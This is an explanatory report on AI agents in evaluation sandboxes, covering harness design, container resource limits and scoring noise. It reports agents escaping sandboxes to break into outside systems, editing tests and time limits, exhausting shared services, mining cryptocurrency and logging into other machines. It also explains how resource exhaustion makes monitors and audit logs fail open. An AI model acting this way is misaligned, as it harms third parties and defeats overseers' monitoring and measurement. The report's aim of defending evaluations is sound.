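# Resource exhaustion and harness manipulation by AI agents in evaluation sandboxes

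## What is an evaluation sandbox, and what does it have to protect?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a file editor, to work on a task over many steps. Developers and independent institutes test agents to find out what they can do. Because an agent can run whatever code it writes, testers confine it to a sandbox, a closed computing environment that keeps its actions from affecting the systems around it.

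Software developers have long used sandboxes to run programs they do not trust. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains that agents need particular care because every command comes directly from the model being tested. Nobody can predict which tools the model will need, how skilled it will be, or whether it will pursue aims its developers did not intend.

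The subject drew wide attention in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that agents had left their sandboxes during a cybersecurity test and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), about tests in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations.

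### One coding task from start to score

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, uses an example to show the parts of an evaluation. An agent must repair a website's login code, which lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty.

The harness is the software that sets up the test, passes the agent's actions to its tools and collects the score. It starts by creating a fresh sandbox, copying the website's code into it and sending the instructions to the model. The model replies with a request to use a tool, perhaps to open the file that handles logins. The harness carries out the request in the sandbox and sends the output back to the model, which then requests an edit, followed by a test of the new code. This loop continues until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on time, steps or text. Throughout the run, the harness records the model's reasoning,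 its tool calls and their results in a transcript.

The grader, which is a program or model, then decides whether the agent passed. For the login flaw, it mainly runs two automated tests, one that sends an empty password and one that sends no password, and the repaired site must reject both. Anthropic's illustrative version also uses a second language model to rate the quality of the code, checks the site's security log for a blocked login, and checks that the agent opened and edited the files it should have. In practice, most coding evaluations rely on the automated tests and a model's rating of quality. The harness stores the result and removes the sandbox. It usually runs the same task several times, since a model may pass on one attempt and fail on the next.

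Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent can write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Graders therefore tend to inspect the environment rather than rely on what the agent wrote, but an agent with a command line can change that environment.

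Much of this machinery sits outside the sandbox. Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software, runs outside and sends commands in, and the model also runs elsewhere. The Inspect documentation, AISI's *Sandboxing*, warns users not to assume more protection than this setup provides. The tools and the grader stay outside even when a user chooses a sandbox, and only the work they explicitly send into it runs there. A setting that cuts off the sandbox's internet access leaves the harness's own connection open, so a web search tool still works.

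### Containers, virtual machines and shared services

Most sandboxes are containers, which the US standards agency NIST (2017) describes as "a form of operating system virtualization combined with application software packaging". A container is an isolated group of processes, packaged with the files they need. It has its own view of the file system and the network, but it shares the host machine's kernel.

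The kernel is the core of an operating system. It allocates memory and processor time and controls access to the disk. *Isolation Levels*, the test platform manual from the independent evaluation organisation METR, explains that code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it. A kernel flaw that an agent can reach from one container therefore puts the host and all its other containers at risk.

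A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. An agent that takes over this kernel must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Even so, much open-source agent software uses ordinary containers for performance and compatibility, according to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026).

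Large evaluations run many sandboxes at once on the same machines, and the sandboxes may also share services. For example, coding agents often have to install software packages, and an operator who does not want to give them internet access can offer an internal package store instead. OpenAI did this before July 2026. Each run had its own container, but many runs fetched packages from a common store. Such a store connects sandboxes that are otherwise separate.

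### What the sandbox protects

A sandbox first has to protect the outside world, meaning the host machine, the evaluator's other systems and everyone on the internet. AISI's sandboxing protocol classifies isolation by what it restricts, namely the agent's tools, its access to the host and its access to the network. On METR's platform, a sandbox starts with no internet access and cannot reach other evaluations.

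Those other evaluations also need protection. Inspect gives every run its own sandbox so that one agent cannot overwrite another's files, but the runs still share processors and memory. AISI's documentation warns that pushing against the limits of the container software can lead to instability and failed evaluations. It shows operators how to cap each container, in one example at one processor and half a gigabyte of memory. If a sandbox can write to a folder on the host, a malicious agent could also change the settings that later runs start with, so Inspect blocks such folders unless the operator overrides this.

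The last thing to protect is the accuracy of the measurement, and isolation alone is not enough to do this. As METR's manual puts it, "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." An agent that never leaves its container can still rewrite the tests that decide its score. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, found models trying this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real past software bugs. CAISI reports that the attempts failed because the scoring system restores the test files before grading.

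### Exhaustion, tampering and escape

Resource exhaustion means using up memory, processes, storage, bandwidth or time until something else fails. It usually affects other runs on the same machine first. It can be accidental, as when a command never finishes or prints endlessly. By default, Inspect limits command output to 10 megabytes and file reads to 100 megabytes, because unlimited data could hang the evaluation or use up its memory. According to its documentation, exceeding these limits usually indicates an error by the model.

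Tampering means changing the grader, the tests, the logs or other parts of the evaluation that the agent was not meant to change. It damages the measurement, even if the machines keep working normally.

An agent that escapes its sandbox endangers the outside world. Marchand and colleagues count a container escape as successful when the agent reads a file on the host that no process inside the container should be able to see. Anthropic distinguishes OpenAI's agents, which exploited an unknown software flaw to get out, from Claude, which used an internet connection that a misconfiguration had left open. The affected organisations suffer a break-in either way, but the difference matters for assigning blame because only OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier.

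In practice, a single run can involve all of these. In one of CAISI's cybersecurity tasks, the agent was supposed to exploit a particular vulnerability that would make a server stop responding. OpenAI's GPT-4o instead overwhelmed the server with data until it went offline. The grader checked only whether the server still responded, so it recorded a success. Exhausting the server's resources had made the measurement wrong without any change to the grader. The OpenAI episode of July 2026 went further, though over many runs. Agents made unauthorised changes to the shared package store, their heavy activity knocked it out of service, and agents later went through it to reach outside systems.

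### Cheating does not require intent

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as acting outside a task's scope, or against its explicit rules, to reach the goal through a shortcut, workaround or unintended solution that the task should not permit. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the agent is supposed to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string, but hacking the machine that hosts the test is outside the task's scope and therefore cheating.

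AISI applies the label "without necessarily implying deceptive intent". When its researchers later asked models about such actions, the models often described them as allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect a genuine misunderstanding.

In the American definition, from Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for CAISI, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has built it, and solves the task in a way that undermines the measurement. CAISI's *Background* to the same work says that the evaluator's intent counts here and the model's does not. A score obtained through a loophole misleads its readers regardless of what the model understood, and it puts models that kept to the spirit of the task at a disadvantage. CAISI treats a model's willingness to violate that spirit as an important but separate question.

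The definitions mostly cover the same runs. They differ when an agent edits test files that the harness will restore anyway, which breaks AISI's rule but doesn't affect the measurement. They can also differ when an agent finds the answer in a configuration file that someone left in the sandbox by mistake, as happened to CAISI. The score is then worthless, even if no rule forbade opening the file. AISI's definition is more useful for counting attempts, and CAISI's for deciding whether to accept a result.

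Unintended solutions are not always bad. Anthropic's guide describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader marked the run as a failure, although the result would have been better for the customer.

### The problem is older than language models

Programs that understand nothing have done much the same. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs by copying the candidates, altering the copies at random, keeping those that score best and repeating the process.

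One example comes from a 1997 graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose method of encoding moves let it choose squares extremely far away. It evolved to open with such a move, which won many games because the opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. The network had no concept of memory or of an opponent's program, but selection rewarded wins, including those caused by crashes.

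Two further cases in the collection involve GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. In one experiment, candidates scored well if their output matched a set of reference files. One candidate tampered with the test by deleting the files. The scoring program then had nothing to compare and gave perfect marks to that candidate and all the others, which corrupted their runs as well. In another project, the researchers limited how much processor time a candidate could use, and evolution produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping does not count as processor time.

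The collection shows that a search for whatever raises a score can lead to resource exhaustion and tampering, even without malice or intelligence. It cannot show how common these behaviors are, because its editors chose the stories for being surprising.

### What the evidence can show

Research on agents offers three kinds of evidence that are better than anecdotes. One is the designed experiment, in which researchers build the situation themselves. Marchand and colleagues put known weaknesses into 18 container set-ups, placed each container inside a virtual machine for safety, told the models to escape and ran every model five times on every task. This design yields success rates with margins of error. Researchers can also test causes by changing one condition, such as whether the agent knows which weakness is present, and measuring how the success rate changes. But because the agents were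 told to escape, the results measure their ability to do so, not how often they would try unprompted.

Other experiments do measure models' inclination to cheat. CAISI's *Background* describes how researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks, on which some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. These results don't show how often models cheat on ordinary tasks.

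Reviews of past transcripts come closer to measuring how often agents cheat in ordinary evaluations. CAISI ran an AI search tool over its old evaluation logs and had people confirm the successful cases. Successful cheating occurred in 0.1% to 4.8% of logs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating, and unsuccessful attempts seemed to be much more common. Hamin and Edelman present these percentages as lower bounds because the tool can miss cases. AISI says the same of its own review, which found that every model attempted to cheat at least some of the time. Such reviews provide only weak evidence about what causes cheating. CAISI had collected its logs for other purposes, the models and number of runs differed between benchmarks, and nobody had varied one condition while holding the others constant.

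Incident reports describe what happened when real barriers failed, often in great detail, but they are a poor guide to how often barriers fail. In its July 2026 report, Anthropic found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 runs, and cautioned that they were "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed that its search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

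At first Anthropic attributed the attacks largely to Claude's belief that everything it reached was part of a simulation. Its researchers then took the recorded runs, edited the evidence shown to the models, and restarted the models partway through. One model, Claude Mythos 5, changed its behaviour little when given stronger signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

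## How can running out of resources weaken containment?

MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists denial of service as the most common consequence of resource exhaustion. The program slows down, crashes or locks out its legitimate users. Exhaustion causes a breach only in some cases, when a security control breaks and lets everything through.

Outages matter for containment because the programs that limit, record and watch a sandbox need memory and processor time themselves, and they often run on the same machine as the sandbox.

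### What can run out, and what limits it

Linux limits resource use mainly through control groups. A control group is a set of processes, and the kernel measures and restricts their combined use of a resource. Container software puts each container in its own group. A new process joins the group of the process that started it, so a program cannot avoid its limit by splitting into many processes. Resources that control groups don't cover need quotas, timeouts or limits for the whole machine.

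| Resource | Usual limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Control group quota | The kernel pauses the group until its next turn |
| Memory | Control group ceiling | The kernel frees what it can, then kills a process |
| Process slots | Control group ceiling | New processes fail to start |
| Disk traffic | Control group rate limit | Reads and writes wait |
| Storage space | Disk quota | Writes fail |
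| Open files | Quota per user, ceiling for the whole machine | Programs cannot open further files |
| Network connections | Ceiling for the whole machine | The kernel drops packets |
| Network bandwidth | Rate limit | Packets wait or get lost |
| Wall-clock time | Timeout in the harness | The harness stops the command or the run |

Processor time is easy to ration because it renews itself. A group of processes with a quota of 50,000 microseconds in every 100,000 can use half of one core's time, after which the kernel pauses it until the next period. Memory can't be rationed this way, because a paused program keeps the memory it holds.

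Wall-clock time needs its own limit, as GenProg's sleeping programs showed.

None of these protections is automatic. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, the settings that cap processor time, memory and the number of processes all default to "max", which means no limit.

### A crashed run

When a group of processes reaches its hard memory limit, the kernel first tries to free memory, for example by discarding cached copies of files. If that doesn't free enough, the kernel's out-of-memory killer ends a process to recover its memory. It chooses only from processes inside that group, so running out of memory ends one run instead of threatening the whole machine.

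By default, the out-of-memory killer can end one process and leave the rest of its group running. In an agent evaluation, it might end a database that the task depends on but leave the agent's command line working, and the agent would then fail a task it could have done. A kernel setting prevents this by making the killer end either all of the group's processes or none of them. The kernel also counts how many processes it has killed in each group and how often the group has hit its process limit. A harness can use these counters to distinguish a crash from an ordinary failure.

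### Harm to neighbouring runs

Limits on individual containers do not protect a machine if their total exceeds the machine's resources. Linux allows this overcommitment, and operators use it because few programs need their full allowance for long.

Suppose a host with 64 GB of memory runs 20 sandboxes and allows each to use up to 8 GB. Together they may use 160 GB. Eight sandboxes at their limit fill the host's memory, even if the other twelve and the host use nothing. If the host needs 4 GB and each of the other sandboxes uses 1 GB, six at their limit are enough to fill it.

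If each sandbox spent a tenth of its time at its limit, independently of the others, six or more would be at their limits together about 1% of the time. This may well happen more often in evaluations, because a harness often starts many runs of the same task at once, and those runs can reach their most demanding step at the same moment.

No sandbox has exceeded its own limit at that point, so the kernel cannot confine the damage to one group. It has to choose a process to kill from the whole machine, and that process could belong to any sandbox or to the host's own services. *Reserve Compute Resources for System Daemons*, a manual page for Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines, describes such a shortage as affecting the whole machine, which can go offline until memory is free again.

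The remedy is to reserve capacity. If the operator sets aside 4 GB for the host and its logs, 60 GB remains, or 3 GB for each of the 20 sandboxes with no overcommitment. An operator whose tasks need 8 GB each can run seven sandboxes at a time. The memory limit affects the evaluation's results as well as the machine's stability, because a task that needs 5 GB to compile its code will fail in a 3 GB sandbox however capable the agent is.

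By default, Kubernetes lets containers use all of a machine's capacity. In the manual's example, the operator of a machine with 32 GiB of memory reserves 2 GiB for Kubernetes, 1 GiB for the operating system and 0.5 GiB as a buffer, which leaves 28.5 GiB for containers. If the containers together use more than that, Kubernetes starts to remove some of them before the machine itself runs out. The engineers who run Wikipedia's servers also began reserving resources. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reserve resources for system daemons on kubernetes nodes* calls their earlier practice of letting containers take everything "a bad idea".

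Linux also offers a softer memory limit, which slows a group of processes down but never invokes the out-of-memory killer. The Linux kernel documentation calls overcommitting this limit "a viable strategy" because a management program has time to grant more memory or end the workload. This strategy probably suits a company's web servers better than an evaluation. An agent that the kernel has slowed may reach its time limit and fail, so its score would depend partly on what other workloads on the machine were doing.

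### Work charged to the wrong group

Limits and reserves work only if the kernel correctly tracks what each container uses. *Houdini's Escape* (Gao, Gu et al., 2019) showed that it often does not. The kernel charges work to the control group of the process that performs it, but a container can cause work that another process performs.

They found four ways for this to happen. The kernel may respond to an event in a container by starting a new program, which belongs to the host's top-level group. It may pass a job to one of its own background threads, which also belong to that group. Services on the host, such as the system log and the container software, also do work in response to what containers do. The kernel also handles some device and network activity in interrupts, which briefly pause the running program, and it doesn't count that time toward any group's usage.

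The researchers measured the effects using containers without special privileges, on a 12-core local machine and a dedicated 36-core server rented from Amazon. In the worst case, a container caused about 200 times as much processor use as the system recorded for it. On the Amazon server, a container that appeared to use less than a quarter of one core kept all 36 busy. A strict limit of 50 processes lowered the ratio of actual to recorded use, but only to about 98 on the local machine and 144 on the server.

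Benchmarks in a neighbouring container lost about 95% of their processor and memory performance on the local machine and about 85% on the server. Moving the two containers to different cores made little difference, because the uncharged work spread over all the cores. In a separate test, a neighbour's sequential disk writes fell to 2% of their normal speed on the local machine and 13% on the server. The official statistics showed no disk traffic from the container responsible, so an operator relying on them would have had no reason to suspect it.

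Stopping the container did not always end the harm. On the local machine, which had a slow disk, log entries piled up in a queue, and the host kept writing them long after the container had gone idle. This backlog could slow the start of the next run on that machine.

Two containers that should have had no contact passed data to each other by slowing the disk and timing the delays. This breached isolation rather than just causing an outage, but the data moved at 2 bits per second, with an error rate of 2%, so a page of text would take hours.

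As a defence, Gao and colleagues propose finer accounting, in which the kernel traces each piece of work back to the container that caused it. This would take a great deal of kernel development and slow the system down. It also would not be enough for operations that make the kernel do work for several containers at once, because it would be unfair to attribute all of that work to the container that triggered it. They recommend rate limits for those operations and a separate control group for logging.

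Developers have since fixed parts of the problem. In 2019 the kernel's maintainers were still building a way to charge containers for delayed disk writes. The current Linux kernel documentation lists five file systems that support it, including the common ext4 and xfs. On other file systems, the charge still goes to the top-level group. If several groups write to the same file at once, the kernel is likely to charge much of the traffic to the wrong one. Gao's summary of a follow-up project, *Securing Containers in Multi-Tenant Environment via Augmenting Linux Control Groups*, reports fixes for multiple vulnerabilities in the software that runs containers.

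Memory accounting had a similar gap. *Making Memory Account Accountable* (2022) presents a tool that searches for places where the kernel allocates memory without counting it against the container that receives it. The tool found 53 exploitable bugs, and kernel developers confirmed 37 of them. Using up memory through such bugs could crash a single machine or a whole cluster. The kernel's documentation still describes its memory tracking as "not completely water-tight".

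Linux uses namespaces, which are separate from control groups, to give each container its own view of the system. Containers sometimes share a namespace, and *Losing the Beat* (2026) reports that this can widen a container's boundary beyond what its control group restricts. The researchers found the problem in all the popular container tools they studied, and identified four new vulnerabilities and one bug. They propose a kernel change that would tie namespaces and control groups together. Switching to a different kind of container doesn't necessarily help. In *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (2025), Yu, Zhan and colleagues examined the same issue in WebAssembly, a format for portable programs that run in their own sandbox.

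### Kernel resources that containers share without a limit

Even perfect accounting covers only the resources someone has thought to count. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Demons in the Shared Kernel*, looked at the kernel's internal tables and counters, which they call abstract resources. One example is the number of open files. Linux keeps a single count for the whole machine, and when the count reaches its maximum, ordinary programs in every container fail to open files, even if the container has plenty of free memory and processor time. They also cannot start new programs, because starting a program means opening its file.

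The older version of Linux control groups, which was standard at the time, had 13 types. Twelve limited physical resources such as memory, and only one limited an abstract resource, the number of processes.

To find out how many others existed, the researchers wrote a program that analysed the kernel's source code and identified 1,844 shared resources that a container could reach. They removed 342 that already had some limit or isolation and 492 that a container could not use up, which left 1,010. They then ran test programs on these and confirmed that a container could repeatedly consume 501 of them. The true number may be higher, since they lacked the hardware to test 92 of the rest and their tests may have missed others.

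The researchers chose seven resources whose importance they understood and exhausted each in turn. All seven tests worked on their own machine. On machines rented from four large cloud providers, six worked at Microsoft, six at Alibaba, five at Amazon and four at Google. At Google, two still worked in gVisor, a more strongly isolated type of container that handles most requests itself before they reach the host's kernel.

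The largest measured slowdown came from delayed disk writes. Linux normally holds new data in memory and copies it to disk later, with a limit on how much data can wait. All containers on the test machine shared that limit, so when one container reached it, the others had to wait for the disk. Write speed fell by 97.3% in a neighbouring container, from 1.2 GB per second to 32.6 MB per second, and by 96.1% for the host's own administrator account.

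In each of the seven tests, programs failed to start, files failed to open, connections dropped or disks slowed down, but the attacking container never gained access to anyone's data. For the cloud tests, the researchers set up their own containers to share a kernel, whereas cloud providers separate customers with virtual machines, so the study doesn't show that one customer could disrupt another this way. An evaluator who runs many containers on one machine is much closer to the test conditions.

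Yang and colleagues consider it impractical to give every abstract resource its own control group, because the extra counting would slow the kernel too much. They recommend virtual machines for security-critical work, since each one has its own kernel and therefore its own counters. Operators who stay with containers can set quotas for each user, which cover five of these resources, block kernel requests their programs do not need, and monitor the most important counts, such as the number of open files. Further protection is up to kernel developers. When the researchers reported the problem to Docker, the company behind the best-known container software, its security team replied that "Linux containers can only use available kernel isolation mechanisms".

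Some of the seven weaknesses have since become less serious. Kernel version 5.10 removed one that made programs wait for random numbers. On supported file systems, newer control groups also give each container its own limit on data waiting to be written to disk. But the kernel still checks the total for the whole machine and applies whichever limit is stricter, so a shortage across the host can still slow every container.

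### Losing the logs

A crash is at least visible. A monitor that runs short of resources may keep working and miss part of what happens.

Linux can keep an audit log, a record of security-related events such as who ran which program. The kernel places each event in a queue, and a separate program writes the queue to disk. Red Hat's support note *Message "audit: backlog limit exceeded"* describes a machine on which a frozen file system caused the queue to reach its limit of 320 records. The kernel counted more than 44,000 lost records. The machine may also have hung, and the person who reported the problem expected to have to switch it off and on again.

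A single busy program can have a similar effect. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studies super producers, processes that generate so many events that the audit software cannot keep up. When the researchers ran such a process alongside malware and an ordinary web server, the overloaded tools dropped events. An audit tool can make programs wait until the log catches up, which keeps the record complete but slows the whole system, or let them carry on, which leaves gaps in the record. The researchers propose isolating the resources that auditing uses, so that one process cannot use up the capacity for recording all the others.

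Missing logs weaken containment even if nothing has escaped, because an operator can no longer tell whether anything did. The usual remedy is to send logs to another machine as events happen. The remote copy survives a crash of the host, and an intruder who takes over the host cannot easily alter entries already sent. But a remote copy cannot include events that were never recorded, and *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) found that existing audit systems were so inefficient that they produced no log entry for the vast majority of attack events.

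The same reasoning applies to the watchdog, a program that checks whether a system is still responding and intervenes if it isn't. A watchdog on the exhausted host may itself be waiting for memory. If it runs on another machine, it can treat a lack of response from the host as an alarm. It also needs a way to intervene that doesn't depend on the host, such as cutting the host's power or network connection, because a hung machine may not execute a shutdown command.

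The harness needs the same protection, because a memory shortage can stop it from recording the transcript if it shares a physical machine with the containers.

### Failing open and failing closed

Suppose a program that checks every connection leaving a sandbox runs out of memory. If the network then forwards connections unchecked, the control has failed open, and the lack of memory has created a way out of the sandbox. If the network blocks them, the control has failed closed, and the run loses its connection. Similarly, if a monitor must approve each action within ten seconds, its operator has to decide what happens when it doesn't answer in time. A rule that treats no answer as approval will fail open whenever the monitor is too overloaded to respond.

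Failing open is sometimes sensible. For example, a company may prefer its spam filter to deliver unchecked mail rather than no mail. If a control fails closed, anyone who can overload it can stop the service. For most evaluations, this is a minor problem, because the operator can repeat a stopped run but cannot undo a connection that has already reached someone else's computer.

Logging can fail closed too. If the harness stops receiving confirmation that new events have reached the remote log, it can freeze the sandbox. Linux can pause every process in a control group and resume them later, so a short interruption doesn't have to end the run. The clock for the agent's time limit should stop during the pause, or the interruption will affect the score.

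Operators can find out whether a control fails open or closed by overloading it on a test system before they run any agents. They should test graders the same way, because CAISI's grader counted an overloaded server as a successful exploit.

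## What have AI agents done with memory, processes and computing power?

AI agents have used up resources by mistake, changed limits to finish a task, and taken computing power they had not been given. Few cases are publicly documented, and some of the best known come from a system that wrote scientific papers.

### Accidental overuse

In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI and its university partners released The AI Scientist, an agent that proposes ideas in machine learning, writes and runs code to test them, and turns the results into a paper. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, attribute several mishaps to "minimal direct sandboxing". In one run the agent wrote an experiment that started a copy of itself, which started another, and the number of processes grew until a person had to step in. In another run it saved a copy of the neural network it was training after every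 update, using nearly a terabyte of storage.

A process limit and a disk quota would have contained both. Lu and colleagues recommended containers, storage limits, and no internet access except to the academic search engine the agent needed.

Two years later, the developers gave a second account in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour. They present the relaunch as one of the agent's "sneaky ways to run code for longer". The 2024 paper gave no motive. A mistake seems the simpler explanation, since a program that restarts itself endlessly gains no useful time and eventually crashes.

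Agents can also respond badly once resources run out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI paused its use after the model got around security restrictions, then added safeguards, including a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it. To test them, OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations. In one replay, file searches had piled up and every command hung. The model tried to stop every process it had permission to, which could have ended other work on the same machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. The new safeguards missed this attempt, which OpenAI rated low severity.

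Many agents together can overload a shared service, as OpenAI's did with their package store on July 4, 2026.

### Changing a limit to finish a task

The AI Scientist had two hours to run each experiment. When an experiment failed or ran out of time, the harness sent the error back to the agent's coding assistant to fix and allowed up to four further attempts. In some cases the agent tried to raise the time limit instead of making its code faster. In one published example, it changed the limit from two hours to four.

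This was more deliberate than the runaway copies, because the edit had no purpose except to get past the limit. It is less clear whether the agent was being defiant. An agent that may edit everything has to infer which obstacles are bugs to fix and which are rules to follow, and the harness had presented the timeout as an error to fix. A human programmer who received the same message might also have raised the limit. The agent's freedom to edit code had helped the developers elsewhere. They had forgotten to create a results folder in one of their templates, and the agent found and fixed the mistake in every run that produced a paper.

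The developers later said such attempts had been "easy to spot and patch", but warned that a more devious agent might be harder to catch. The most reliable fix is probably to enforce the time limit from outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot edit it.

### Taking computing power nobody granted

The cryptocurrency case happened during training, not in an evaluation. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes the development of ROME, an open-source coding agent. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in sandboxes and the training software adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations to earn digital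 coins.

The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, it found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was running code. The team could also see in the logs that the model had started the commands that led to the traffic.

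According to the team, the model had diverted graphics processors (GPUs) from training to cryptocurrency mining. It also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Such a connection can give someone outside remote access, even if the firewall blocks incoming traffic. The task instructions did not call for either action, and neither was needed to complete the tasks.

The team calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. Instrumental normally means useful for some further goal, but the team doesn't say what goal mining would have served. Its account doesn't mention any earnings, an owner of the coins, or reasoning by the model about money. It doesn't support the commentary that followed when the case drew wide attention in March 2026, which ranged from claims that the agent had broken out for gain to claims that the team had staged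 the incident. The account also includes no transcript, so outsiders can't tell whether the model chose to mine or ran a downloaded program without knowing what the program did.

In response, the team sorted the unsafe behaviour in its logs into categories and built training tasks with hidden temptations, such as a coding task that encourages the agent to change protected system files. It then produced examples of safe behaviour for the model to learn from. This may make the model less likely to misuse its tools, but it doesn't block the route the traffic took. The report describes a sandbox manager with rules for each sandbox's outgoing traffic, but its account of the incident doesn't explain how the traffic got past those rules or mention any change to them. Blocking all traffic that a task doesn't need would have cut off the mining whatever its cause.

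OpenAI's long-running model did something milder in another replay. It found that a computing resource it had been using was gone, then explored and logged in to other running machines belonging to the same user. It also tried and failed to access other employees' machines. OpenAI found no good reason for this. But the company doesn't report that the model ran any work on the machines it logged in to, so the case is better evidence of an agent looking for resources than of one taking them. The new safeguards missed this too, and OpenAI again judged it low severity.

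### How much memory an ordinary task needs

Agents can exhaust a machine's resources without misbehaving. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded coding agents' memory and processor use every second, with no resource limits in place. They ran Anthropic's agent software, Claude Code, on 111 software engineering tasks using the model GLM-4.7-Flash, and on 33 of the same tasks using Claude Haiku 4.5.

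The agent software alone used a steady 185 MB or so. Running tests or installing packages typically raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, in bursts of one or two seconds. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB across tasks. In the most extreme case, a task on a medical imaging library, memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB. The processors were mostly idle, averaging 13% of one core for Haiku and 8% for GLM, so memory determines how many agents fit on a machine.

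These short bursts make it hard to set a fixed memory limit. A limit set at the peak leaves more than 90% of the memory idle, and one near the average kills the run during its first large test. Past runs are a poor guide to the right limit, because agents choose different approaches each time. Three attempts at one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions.

Memory use can also grow during a run. In 85% of the Haiku tasks and 97% of the GLM tasks, the agent ran the same tests at least three times in a row. Up to 502 MB of memory from earlier attempts stayed occupied, so a limit high enough for the first attempt may be too low for a later one. A program that watches memory and adjusts the limit may react too late. At the fastest growth the researchers saw, 3 GB per second, memory grows by another 150 MB during a delay of 50 milliseconds.

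However, short bursts rarely coincide by chance. If the 20 independent sandboxes in the earlier example spent 2% of their time at their limits instead of 10%, the chance of six or more being at their limits at once would fall from about 1% to about two in a million. Runs of the same task that start together may still peak together, because the researchers found that memory use tended to peak about two thirds of the way through a run.

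In this study the agent software ran inside the container, so killing the container would also have destroyed the agent's conversation with the model. Zheng and colleagues propose giving each command its own control group and slowing or freezing the command when memory runs short. If a command still fails, the agent receives a message suggesting a less demanding approach. They tested the slowing on recordings of three runs that together needed about 1,233 MB on a system with 1,100 MB. The kernel killed one of the runs without the new controls, but all three finished with them.

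The prototype has not yet managed live agents, and the measurements cover one agent framework and one benchmark. In an evaluation, the messages could also change the test, since only agents that run short of memory receive advice.

### How a memory limit changes the score

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's own resource limits were distorting its results. Its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container the resources that the benchmark recommended, but killed it as soon as it exceeded them. The leaderboard's system let containers exceed their limits briefly.

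Anthropic then compared six settings, from strict limits to none, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. It published these results for three of them:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No significant change |
| None | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher |

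Tripling the limit prevented most of the crashes but barely raised the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limit raised the score by almost 4 more points, while errors fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, those successes would explain less than half of the increase.

The rest came from approaches that only work with plenty of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data science packages, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. The memory limit determines which approach succeeds, which changes what the benchmark measures.

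The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Chance can hide a difference that small. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. Repeating the tasks averages out this randomness but doesn't remove the effect of different memory limits.

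Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify two resource levels for each task, a guaranteed minimum for the container and a higher limit at which the system kills it. The gap should be wide enough to absorb brief bursts, but narrow enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this test. Until benchmarks document and match their settings, Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences of less than 3 points.

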